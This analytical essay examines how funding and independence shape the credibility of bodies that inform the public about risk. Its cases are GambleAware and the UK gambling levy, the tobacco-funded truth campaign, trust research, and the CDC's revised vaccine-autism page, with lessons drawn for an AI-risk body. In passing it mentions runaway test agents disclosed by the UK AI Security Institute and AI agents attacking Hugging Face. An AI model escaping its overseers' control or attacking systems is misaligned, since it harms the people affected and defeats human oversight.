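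### A charity its donors helped to run

GambleAware began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. Gambling companies chose how much to give it and when. GambleAware's legacy report, written with the consultancy New Philanthropy Capital as GambleAware prepared to close, says the Gambling Act 2005 reinforced this arrangement by not setting out any other way to raise money. This understates ministers' responsibility. According to the Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms*, the compulsory levy that replaced donations in 2025 rests on section 123 of the same Act, so ministers could have made the companies pay for most of the two decades before that.

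In 2009 the charity and its partners separated fundraising from spending to try to keep donors out of spending decisions. The charity, by then called the GREaT Foundation, collected the donations, and a new Responsible Gambling Fund decided how to spend them. The separation was sensible in principle, but in 2011 the government and others concluded that it was not working, and the two bodies merged in 2012. GambleAware's history does not explain why the arrangement failed. A fundraiser that has to keep donors content and a fund that does not will probably disagree at some point about what donors will tolerate.

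Donors gave up their seats on the board slowly, and people connected to gambling companies helped govern the charity for most of its first 16 years. In November 2012, half the trustees still had links to the industry. The charity took the name GambleAware and appointed an independent chair in 2016, and by 2018 none of its trustees had industry ties.

The donations were only partly voluntary. The Gambling Commission, the regulator, required operators to contribute to research, education or treatment every year, as the government's guidance on the *Statutory gambling levy* explains, but it let them choose the amount. GambleAware asked for 0.1 per cent of gross gambling yield, roughly what customers lose. In 2020 the five largest operators pledged £100 million over four years, in rising instalments. (A footnote in the legacy report says four operators, probably because two of the five had just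 merged.) The pledge let GambleAware plan ahead for the first time, but it also left the charity dependent for much of its income on a handful of companies, which would decide again in 2024 how much to give.

### Safeguards and the 2024 complaint

After 2018, GambleAware's protections against donor influence were about as good as a charity that depends on donations can have. It had a policy on which gifts to accept and a protocol for contact with donors, and it reported its sources of funding every quarter. In 2022 it set up a council of people harmed by gambling, and the council's chair advised the trustees at their meetings. GambleAware says it never acted on a gambling operator's request about how to use the money.

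GambleAware also took positions its donors had little reason to like. From 2017 it argued for a statutory levy, which was bound to cost the companies far more than their donations, and it told Parliament that the rules on gambling advertising and sponsorship should be tighter. This is decent evidence that it was actually independent. But in February 2022 NHS England ended its joint funding arrangement with GambleAware for specialist gambling clinics, by letter and without discussing it first.

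In March 2024 Annie Ashton, whose husband Luke had taken his own life because of gambling, and the campaigner Will Prochaska complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, supported them. Its *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024) summarised their argument that GambleAware had relied on industry money for so long that all its activities followed the industry's framing of the problem. The complainants did not have to show that a company had dictated any particular message. Vixio's *Group Calls For Charity Commission Probe Of UK's GambleAware* reported that they had singled out Bet Regret, an advertising campaign that ended in 2021. It asked people to think twice before an impulsive bet, and so addressed the gambler's behaviour rather than the product.

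The Commission opened a case and closed it in July. A spokesperson said it had received "the necessary assurance" that the trustees were taking appropriate steps to keep the charity independent, and that it had given them advice (Civil Society, *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case*, 2024). GambleAware (2024) published a stronger sentence from the closing letter, which said the Commission was satisfied that industry funding did not affect decisions about the charity's activities. The legacy report later described this as a finding of "no evidence of industry influence". That goes a little further than the Commission's public statement, since accepting trustees' assurances about their procedures does not amount to a thorough search for influence. The Commission had earlier closed a similar case on similar grounds about YGAM, a charity that delivered a £10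 million education programme for the industry's trade body (Focus Gaming News, *YGAM*).

Hannah Greer, campaigns manager at the Good Law Project, told Civil Society that the decision conflicted with the NHS's refusal of GambleAware's money, and that the charity was "parroting the industry line" that self-restraint was the answer to gambling harm. She wanted the charity to tell the public that 60 per cent of the industry's profits come from the 5 per cent of customers classed as problem gamblers or at risk.

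Greer and the Commission could both be right. The Commission asked whether donors influenced the trustees' decisions. Greer objected to the advice itself, which could suit the companies even if the trustees had chosen it freely. A charity that had developed under a mixed board, and still had its name and staff from that period, might keep treating gambling as a matter of personal responsibility without anyone telling it to.

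GambleAware partly conceded the criticism of Bet Regret. In its legacy report, it said that evaluations had shown the limits of raising awareness, and that it had learned to present harm as the result of heavy marketing and of gambling being treated as normal. Its next big campaign, Let's Open Up About Gambling, began in 2023 and tried to reduce the shame that keeps people from seeking help. An evaluation found that calls and messages to the national helpline rose by 9 per cent. The change of approach was reasonable, but it came five years after the last industry-linked trustee had left.

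In April 2025 a committee of MPs heard evidence on gambling harms, and GambleAware's chief executive, Zoë Osmond, wrote to its chair to complain of "unsubstantiated claims" about her charity's independence, according to *GambleAware defends legacy against inaccuracies of Select Committee* in the trade publication SBC News (2025). People closer to the industry had the opposite complaint. In SBC News' account of the charity's last day (2026), the editor Steve Hoare said GambleAware had "adopted the prohibitionist rhetoric of anti-gambling campaigners", and the consultant Dan Waugh thought it had become more interested in lobbying than in evidence. Criticism from both sides suggests that GambleAware did not merely serve its donors, but by the end it had few allies prepared to defend it.

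### What industry-funded messages leave out

Researchers can partly test the argument about framing by comparing what industry-funded bodies tell the public with the science. The most cited attempt, *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues, 2018), examined what 27 organisations funded by drinks companies were publishing about cancer in late 2016. Most were national charities or "responsible drinking" bodies. Of 26 websites, 24 distorted or misrepresented the evidence in some way, most often about breast and bowel cancer.

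The researchers sorted the problems into three kinds, which could leave readers misinformed even when nearly every sentence on a website was accurate. Some organisations denied the link between alcohol and cancer or left it out. Some distorted it, for instance by implying that only heavy drinkers were at risk, although the risk of breast cancer rises at quite low levels of drinking. Others distracted from it by listing so many causes of cancer that alcohol seemed a minor one.

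The study was qualitative, so the total of 24 depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as distortion, and they were already critical of the industry. It also could not show whether independent health websites were any better. A later study from the same group, *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019), addressed this by comparing 23 industry-funded organisations with 19 public health ones. The industry-funded organisations were significantly less likely to mention fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, the damage that drinking in pregnancy can do to a child, or to advise that no amount of alcohol is safe in pregnancy. They were also more likely to stress scientific uncertainty. The two groups may differ in ways other than funding, but the omissions all favoured alcohol companies.

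Studies of gambling messages are fewer and mostly look at how the messages frame the problem. *The politics and fantasy of the gambling education discourse* (van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and Petticrew, 2022) analysed industry-funded teaching materials for young people in the UK. It found that the materials treated gambling as a normal part of life and attributed harm to individuals' poor choices, peer pressure and faulty thinking. They taught children to manage themselves but taught them little about how companies design and sell their products. The study did not count how often these themes appeared or measure what pupils believed afterwards.

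The slogan "When the fun stops, stop" came from the Senet Group, a body that several large bookmakers set up in 2014. For years it appeared on betting shop windows and in television adverts, with the word "fun" printed larger than the rest. *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message on online gambling behaviour* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised online experiments in which British gamblers received real money to bet on football or roulette, and some of them saw the slogan. Those who saw it did not bet noticeably less. The experiments measured betting only while the message was on the screen, so the slogan could still influence people slowly. But the companies had promoted it for years without good evidence that it worked, and they had no commercial reason to look for any.

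None of these studies tested the campaigns GambleAware ran after its board became independent, so they do not prove that it did anything wrong. They do show why a donor protocol would not satisfy a critic.

### Payment by law

The statutory levy began in April 2025. Each licensed operator pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield for the previous year. Online operators and companies that make gambling software pay 1.1 per cent. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 per cent. Bingo halls, adult arcades and bookmakers at racecourses pay 0.2 per cent. Family arcades, pool betting and makers of gambling machines pay 0.1 per cent, and society lotteries pay the same rate on what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery is exempt. An online company whose customers lose £50 million in a year owes £550,000, whereas GambleAware used to ask such a company for £50,000.

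The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, which NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission. Prevention, which includes most public education, gets 30 per cent, shared between the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, part of the health department, and the same two governments. The remaining 20 per cent is for research, and UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, handles most of it. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share for 2025–26 at £22.1 million, some of which pays for a new evidence centre led by four universities. A little also goes to the Gambling Commission, which collects the levy under the direction of ministers.

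Under the levy, companies no longer choose how much to give or to whom, so no firm can reduce its payment because it dislikes an advertisement. The government also separated education from the industry more strictly than the Charity Commission had. To receive OHID's first grants, listed in its *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026), charities had to promise to take no direct industry money after 1 April 2026, except from lotteries. They also had to review any materials they had produced "while in receipt of industry or GambleAware funding". OHID thus treated money that had passed through GambleAware much like money straight from a bookmaker, less than two years after the Commission had accepted that GambleAware was independent.

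### The closure and the complaints since

GambleAware's trustees announced in July 2025 that the charity would close by 31 March 2026, and their chair welcomed the levy, which the charity had campaigned for (GambleAware (2025)). SBC News reported that the trustees had hoped to run the new system. Ministers chose three public bodies instead.

The handover went badly. GambleAware's chief executive, Anna Hargrave, wrote to MPs the day before it closed. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), a summary with extracts, quotes her warning that "no entity will be operating as system leader" from 1 April and that nobody had published a national strategy. She said some commissioners had taken up GambleAware's offers of help too late or not at all. GambleAware spent £8.3 million in its last year keeping other organisations running. It gave OHID its brand,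 website and campaigns, but closed a self-help app with more than 10,000 users. Hargrave was defending an organisation that the government had chosen not to use, though she could easily be right about the lack of a strategy.

Charities complained about the speed of the new grants. The Gambling Lived Experience Network said OHID had announced its decisions 13 days before the new funding period began (SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026)). The government had to offer three-month emergency grants to organisations that had lost their funding. Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, ended a free joint programme with two other organisations and said OHID would not fund Gamban because it was a limited company.

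An opinion article, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), made the more serious accusation that long-established charities had won out again. It said OHID had rejected several newer, independent charities on unspecified due diligence or eligibility grounds, while established ones with healthy reserves from years of industry money "were waved through". The first list of grants, published in April, gave £25.4 million to 33 organisations. GamCare, which had run the national helpline on industry money, received the most, just over £4 million. YGAM received £3 million. GamCare also held £16 million in reserve, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). Experience and solvency are legitimate reasons to choose a grantee, but charities in this field had mostly gained both with the industry's help.

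In November OHID added seven organisations and raised the total to £39.7 million. The additions included Gamban and Chapter One, a prevention programme run by Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Chapter One's provisional award was £3.06 million, slightly more than YGAM's (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). The programme openly contests the industry's "gamble responsibly" message, and the state research funder is also paying for its evaluation (London South Bank University, 2026, *New funding for gambling harm programme built on lived experience and evidence*). Chapter One's funding answers much of LabourList's complaint and shows that levy money can reach the industry's critics.

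But the levy has shifted dependence from the industry to the government. GambleAware could publicly call for a ban on gambling advertisements before 9 p.m., as it did in its final letter. Officials in OHID cannot campaign against their own government's policy, and a charity that wants its two-year grant renewed may hesitate to. The levy also falls under the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which is responsible for the gambling industry. Waugh noted that the levy is a share of what gamblers lose, so effective warnings would shrink the budget for later ones. That is tolerable while demand for help is rising, but a fixed sum adjusted for inflation would avoid the problem.

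### A foundation created by a lawsuit

In November 1998, 46 American states settled with the four largest cigarette makers (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard) over the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, accept limits on their marketing, and pay for a national foundation to reduce youth smoking. The foundation, named the American Legacy Foundation, started work in 1999 and renamed itself Truth Initiative in 2015, after its best-known campaign.

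The agreement gave the companies no say in who ran the foundation. The national associations of state attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two of its 11 directors from among their own members. Those six chose the other five, who had to be experts in public health, medicine or child psychology. Politicians therefore held a majority, a possible threat to the board's independence, since Ennser-Jedenastik found that governing parties tend to place their people in independent agencies. But these politicians came from many states and both parties, and several had just sued the cigarette makers.

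The companies owed the foundation $25 million a year for ten years, unconditionally. They also owed $1.45 billion to a public education fund that paid for the advertising ($250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years). After 2003, they owed the $300 million only if the companies that had joined the settlement had sold at least 99.05 per cent of the country's cigarettes in the previous year.

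The large payments to the foundation stopped because the participating companies' market share had fallen. Those companies made nearly all American cigarettes when the states signed the settlement, but they raised their prices to cover what they owed, and small manufacturers outside the agreement undercut them. The settlement thus helped to end the foundation's main income, and no company had to cancel anything or explain itself. The formula tied funding for public education to market share, which had nothing to do with how many teenagers smoked. A levy on AI developers that covered only today's large companies would carry the same risk.

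The states also agreed that the foundation could not lobby or take part in politics, and that the education fund could not pay for "any personal attack on, or vilification of, any person", company or government agency. The agreement didn't define "personal attack" or "vilification". This clause gave each tobacco company a legal means of challenging an advertisement it disliked, and GambleAware's donors never had anything like it.

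### Lorillard and the dog walker

The foundation's *truth* campaign, launched in 2000, drew on research suggesting that teenagers resented manipulation more than they feared illness, so its advertisements were about the tobacco companies. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking. In a radio spot, a man who said he was a dog walker called Lorillard and offered to sell it dog urine, because cigarettes contain urea.

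Lorillard said that this and other advertisements broke the ban on personal attacks and vilification, and early in 2002 it threatened to sue. The foundation went to court first, asking the Delaware Court of Chancery to declare that it had done nothing wrong, because waiting would have let the company choose when and where to sue. Lorillard brought its own claim in North Carolina, where it had its headquarters. If Lorillard had won, the foundation might have had to abandon its style of advertising and perhaps repay money.

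The case depended on the meaning of two undefined terms, "vilification" and "personal attack". Lorillard wanted them read broadly enough to cover ridicule of a named company. That would have made the campaign nearly impossible, because any honest account of how companies had marketed cigarettes would lower people's opinion of them. The Chancery court ruled for the foundation in 2005, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in July 2006. The judges gave the words their ordinary dictionary meanings and read them in light of the settlement's purpose, which was to stop young people smoking. Lorillard's staff may have found the call offensive, but the advertisements were irreverent rather than the kind of abuse those words describe.

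The ruling protected the foundation's right to criticise its funders. But the case took more than four years, and an organisation without hundreds of millions of dollars might have settled by toning down its advertisements. The education payments had ended three years before the foundation won.

### Whether the advertisements worked

The "truth" antismoking campaign's advertisements reached some American television markets much more often than others. In *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) used a large annual survey of pupils aged roughly 13 to 18 to test whether smoking fell further where the advertisements appeared more often, after allowing for other influences. Between 1999 and 2002 the share of pupils who smoked fell from 25.3 to 18.0 per cent. The researchers attributed about 22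 per cent of that fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign, which meant roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002.

This is good evidence by the standards of advertising campaigns, because the effect grew with exposure, but it is not a randomised trial. Cigarette prices rose sharply in the same years, many states ran their own programmes, and markets that saw more of the advertisements could have differed in ways the model missed. The foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, and its research staff were among the authors, so the study warrants some of the caution given to industry-funded evaluations, although the survey data came from the University of Michigan, which had no stake in the result.

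Tobacco companies ran their own campaigns at the same time, which allows a rough comparison. Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" told teenagers they could choose not to smoke, and didn't mention the company. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) surveyed about 6,900 people aged 12 to 17 before the *truth* campaign and 10,700 about ten months after it began. Those who had seen *truth* were more hostile to tobacco, while those who had seen the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to say they might smoke in the next year.

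Because the foundation was assessing its competitor, a separate team's study matters more. In *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) studied more than 100,000 pupils. The companies' advertisements aimed at young people made no clear difference. Among older pupils, each additional viewing of the advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking was associated with about 12 per cent higher odds of having smoked in the past month. This is a correlation, and it's hard to say why a message to parents would encourage their children to smoke. But neither study found that the companies' advertisements reduced smoking.

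### Doubted in one country, sued in the other

GambleAware would have done better than the American foundation on several formal tests of independence. No written rule limited what it could say about a company, and by 2018 it had a board of independent trustees and published its funding every quarter. The foundation had a gagging clause and a board made up mostly of politicians. But the foundation's donors could not punish it by giving less, because the sums were fixed until 2003, and Lorillard had to persuade a judge to act against it. A British operator that objected to a campaign could have donated less the following year. GambleAware's pledges and protocols made this less likely, but outsiders could not tell whether the possibility had affected what it published.

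The quarrel with Lorillard also gave the foundation a credibility that no protocol could give GambleAware. A cigarette company was suing it for being too rude, so few people could suspect it of going easy on the industry. GambleAware deliberately avoided such confrontations. It relied on its research to answer critics, and it disagreed with donors in consultation responses and evidence to committees, which few gamblers read. Some people interviewed for its legacy report called this approach cautious.

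Differences between the two products explain some of the contrast. By 1998 American lawsuits had forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. The *truth* campaign could quote these documents, and its message was simply not to smoke. Most people who gamble do so without serious harm, and GambleAware had to address them as well as addicts. An advertisement that mocked bookmakers might have pleased campaigners but put off the customers who most needed the helpline.

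The American foundation survived the loss of its main income because it had saved and invested a large part of the early payments, and those investments have since provided most of its funding. It spent much less on advertising than in its first years, but had no obligations to donors. GambleAware had no such endowment. When the levy began, it stopped taking industry money, relied on its reserves and regulatory settlements, and spent what remained on an orderly closure.

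## What makes people believe a source on risk

GambleAware's safeguards never satisfied its critics, while the *truth* campaign had fewer formal protections but was easier to believe. Psychologists and pollsters have studied for decades why people believe some sources on risk and not others. The factors they have found overlap only partly with the legal protections that political scientists count.

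### Easier to lose than to gain

The best-known finding is that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 American students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each of 45 invented news items about how it was run would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a report that the plant had falsified its records, moved the ratings much further than good news did. Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident happens on a particular day and makes headlines, while a safe year goes unnoticed. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news, and those who distrust an organisation tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds.

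The only piece of good news that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. Neither public-information bodies nor France's local nuclear commissions have that power.

Students' reactions to imaginary headlines are weak evidence about real trust, and later researchers found other explanations for the result. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of the replications, describes two. Slovic's bad events may have been more extreme than his good ones, or people who already disliked nuclear power may have accepted the bad news and dismissed the good.

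Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested the second explanation in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. On average, bad news again had the greater effect. But people with firm opinions on either side read the news in line with what they already thought, while those in the middle gave more weight to bad news. Earlier surveys about the nuclear and food industries had similarly found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Slovic's principle therefore seems to describe undecided people best, and there are probably a lot of them on a subject as new as AI.

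### Knowledge, openness and concern

Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, used survey data to test six hypotheses about why people believe what companies, officials and citizens' groups tell them about environmental hazards. The data supported all six. The most important was that trust depends on whether people see the source as knowledgeable, as open and honest, and as caring about the people at risk. But the evidence is a correlation between survey answers, and people who like an organisation for some other reason may well credit it with all three qualities.

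Formal independence isn't one of the three. It could contribute to an impression of honesty, if people know about it.

Peters and colleagues then examined what would make each kind of source more credible. Companies gained most from appearing to care, government from appearing committed, and citizens' groups from appearing expert. In each case, the source gained by contradicting people's poor opinion of it. Experiments on persuasion have found a similar effect. In 1966, Elaine Walster and her colleagues found that a convicted criminal who argued for giving the courts more power was about as persuasive as a public official who argued the same. He was unpersuasive when he argued for giving them less, which people expected him to want.

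The UK AI Security Institute's report on its own runaway test agents should gain credibility because few people expect a government body to volunteer its mistakes. Such a disclosure is more believable only if the audience understands that it goes against the source's interest, which is often unclear with AI developers. When a developer warns that its models are dangerously capable, some people take the warning as an admission and others as advertising.

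### The same words from different sources

Experimenters can test how much a source matters by giving people identical text and changing only the name attached to it. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this at Yale in 1951 with about 200 students, who read articles on subjects such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, the trusted sources moved a net 23 per cent of opinions towards the article's position, and the distrusted ones moved about 7 per cent. Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had gone, apparently because the students remembered the claims better than where they had read them.

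What people learn from a source is separate from whether they trust it. Credibility probably matters most in the first days after an incident, when people have to decide whether to keep using a product. Over a longer period, a false claim from a source nobody respects can do nearly as much damage as one from a respected source.

Disclosing who paid for a study can have a large effect on how much readers trust it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with public funding. Disclosing company funding reduced the doctors' willingness to prescribe about as much for rigorous trials as for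 poor ones.

Members of the public react at least as strongly. In an experiment published in 2017, John Besley and colleagues described a research partnership on food risks to American adults. When the partners included a food company, 77 per cent of participants had something negative to say about the partnership, against 28 per cent when no food company was involved. Two years later the same group tested whether safeguards would repair the damage and published the results as *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research*. That finding closely fits GambleAware's experience.

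These experiments showed the funder's name to participants who had agreed to read carefully. Ordinary readers often don't notice it, so disclosure probably has a smaller effect in daily life, except when a newspaper runs a story about the funding, as happened with Epoch AI and the UN panel.

### Whom people trust on AI

Most surveys about AI ask whom people trust to build, use or regulate it, and few ask whom they would believe about its dangers. The answers are only a rough guide to which sources people believe on risk, since a person may well accept a university's warning about a chatbot without having any view on whether universities should run one.

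The closest survey question covers technology in general. For its 2024 Trust Barometer, the public relations firm Edelman asked people in 28 countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about new innovations and technologies. Scientists and "someone like me" each scored 74 per cent, while journalists and government leaders each scored under half. In the same year the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford, asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US whom they trusted to make responsible use of generative AI. About half trusted scientists and healthcare professionals. Fewer than a third trusted politicians, social media companies or the news media.

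Surveys from 2025 show much the same order of trust. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found more confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations than in governments or commercial firms to develop and use AI in the public interest. In the United States, the Pew Research Center reported in April that 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Gallup and Bentley University found that 31 per cent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 per cent two years earlier. In another Gallup survey, 72 per cent said independent experts should test whether AI is safe, far more than chose the government or the companies.

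The last result may overstate support for a public-information body, because "independent experts" is an attractive phrase and respondents were free to imagine whichever experts they liked. They might think less of a real institute with a named director, a budget and a record of findings they disagreed with.

Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI was already divided by party. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States the figure was 44 per cent, with 54 per cent among Republicans and people leaning Republican and 36 per cent among Democrats and people leaning Democratic. A Republican was president at the time. All these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted since.

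People may increasingly ask AI about its risks. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Americans who use a chatbot every day rose from 6 to 11 per cent, and the share who use AI search results every day rose from 7 to 15 per cent. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous chatbots are gets the answer through a developer's product, even if the answer draws on independent work.

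### A web page on vaccines and autism

The clearest recent case of political control over public information about risk comes from American health policy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes health advice, while the Food and Drug Administration licenses vaccines. The CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, has led since February 2025.

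For years the CDC's website had said that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the agency replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out a link. The new page also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, attributes the revision to Kennedy and notes that a large body of research has disproved the link. Professional bodies including the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics condemned the revision.

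The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, with a footnote attributing the decision to an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator who chairs the health committee. *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, quotes one of the centre's directors as saying that this honoured the letter of Kennedy's pledge to Cassidy but not its spirit.

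Eight months later the CDC edited the page again. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the footnote no longer mentioned Cassidy and said instead that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. Nothing else on the page changed. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" and said he would support the administration's nominee to run the CDC. He and the department had negotiated the wording of a scientific page as part of a deal about an appointment. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* reports that the page still said studies had not ruled out a link.

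### Whether the polls can blame the page

The share of American adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77 per cent in March 2025 to 50 per cent a year later, according to *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. The share had stayed around 75 per cent since 2022. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked more narrowly in January 2026 whether people trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines, and 47 per cent did. TechTarget's *47% of patients trust CDC, down from start of RFK Jr. tenure* lists KFF's earlier totals.

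| When | Who asked, and about what | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | KFF, vaccine information | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| March 2025 | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, health recommendations | 77% | 92% | 63% |
| September 2025 | KFF, vaccine information | 50% | 64% | close to 43% |
| 19 November 2025 | *The CDC changes its page* | | | |
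| 21–24 November 2025 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, vaccine information | 52% | no significant difference by party | |
| January 2026 | KFF, vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |

These polls can't show that the page caused the fall. Only KFF asked the same question shortly before and after the change, and its overall figure fell by three points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the drop in KFF's series had happened by September 2025, after Kennedy had dismissed and replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Among Democrats, the figure fell nine points from September to January, which is just enough to be statistically significant given a margin of error of about six points on each figure.

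Events other than the page could also have affected trust. In early January 2026, about a week before KFF's interviews, the administration cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child. Of those who had heard about the new schedule, 53 per cent said it made them trust the health agencies less and 14 per cent said more. The Harvard polls were taken a year apart, and a great deal happened at the CDC in between.

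Few people seem to have known what the page said. Within a week of the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center showed 1,006 adults the old and new statements and asked which was on the CDC's site. Half were not sure, 20 per cent chose the new one and 19 per cent chose the old one. The heading left over from the old version probably added to the confusion. The page could still have damaged trust among people who heard about the row without learning the details, but no poll reported results for them separately.

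### Testing the wording itself

In an experiment published in *Science* in April 2026, Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna and his colleagues randomly divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the CDC's old statement, another read the new one and a third read neither. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. CIDRAP reports that those who read the new text judged vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get them, trusted the CDC less and were more open to conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

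Because people were randomly assigned a version, the wording must have caused these differences. But both versions came from the CDC, and the experiment did not vary whether people knew that a politician had ordered the change. It therefore shows that a misleading statement reduces trust in an agency, but not how much the interference itself reduces it. The effect of reading a single text online may also be short-lived. Böhm and his colleagues think it plausible that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but they did not measure this.

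*Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, the home institution of one of the researchers, rejects the conclusion that admitting uncertainty always damages trust. The harm came from stressing doubt where the evidence leaves very little. On AI the doubt is often real, so the UK institute's directors were right to put "highly uncertain" in their letter. The Copenhagen account recommends that authorities document changes to their messages openly, match the messages to the evidence and test them on people beforehand. An AI body could do all of this without a new law.

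### Do people only believe whoever agrees with them?

A sceptic could use the same polls to argue that independence hardly matters, because people caught up in a partisan quarrel trust a body if they think it is on their side. The Harvard figures support this, with Democrats' trust in the CDC falling from 92 to 34 per cent in a year while Republicans' rose slightly. AP-NORC's figures give stronger support. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. The White House had changed hands, and Republicans' trust nearly doubled while the new president was tightening his control over the agencies.

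In a 2011 experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans the excellent credentials of fictional scientists and randomly varied the position each scientist took on a disputed risk such as climate change. People were far more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy expert when he took the side usually favoured by people with their cultural outlook. Credentials did not settle whom people trusted, and fixed terms of office in a body's founding statute are even less likely to.

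Partisanship doesn't easily explain every result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whose recommendation people would accept if the CDC, a government agency, and the AMA, a doctors' association, disagreed about a vaccine's safety. Among all respondents, 35 per cent chose the AMA and 16 per cent the CDC. Republicans also chose the AMA, by 31 per cent to 13, even though the CDC had just moved towards the view more of them held. When asked which CDC statement was closer to their own view, 48 per cent of Republicans chose the new one and 33 per cent the old. Their support for the AMA was modest, since a third of them would have accepted neither body's recommendation.

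People also distinguish an institution from its leaders. SSRS's *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders*, based on a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, reports significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in their leaders. People's confidence in their own doctors barely changed, at 87 per cent in August 2026 and 88 per cent two years earlier, while confidence in the CDC and two other federal health agencies fell from 72–74 per cent to 59–61 per cent (Medical Economics, 2026). Patients know their doctors personally, which no national body can imitate. The confidence in career scientists is more encouraging for a new institute, because it suggests that people respect experts whom politicians did not choose.

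Formal independence probably persuades few people directly. Hardly anyone reads a statute, and KFF found that only 34 per cent of Americans were confident that federal health agencies could act without outside interference. A year into Kennedy's tenure as health secretary, Democrats were somewhat more confident than Republicans, 41 per cent to 33, so opinions about an agency's independence don't closely follow what is happening to the agency.

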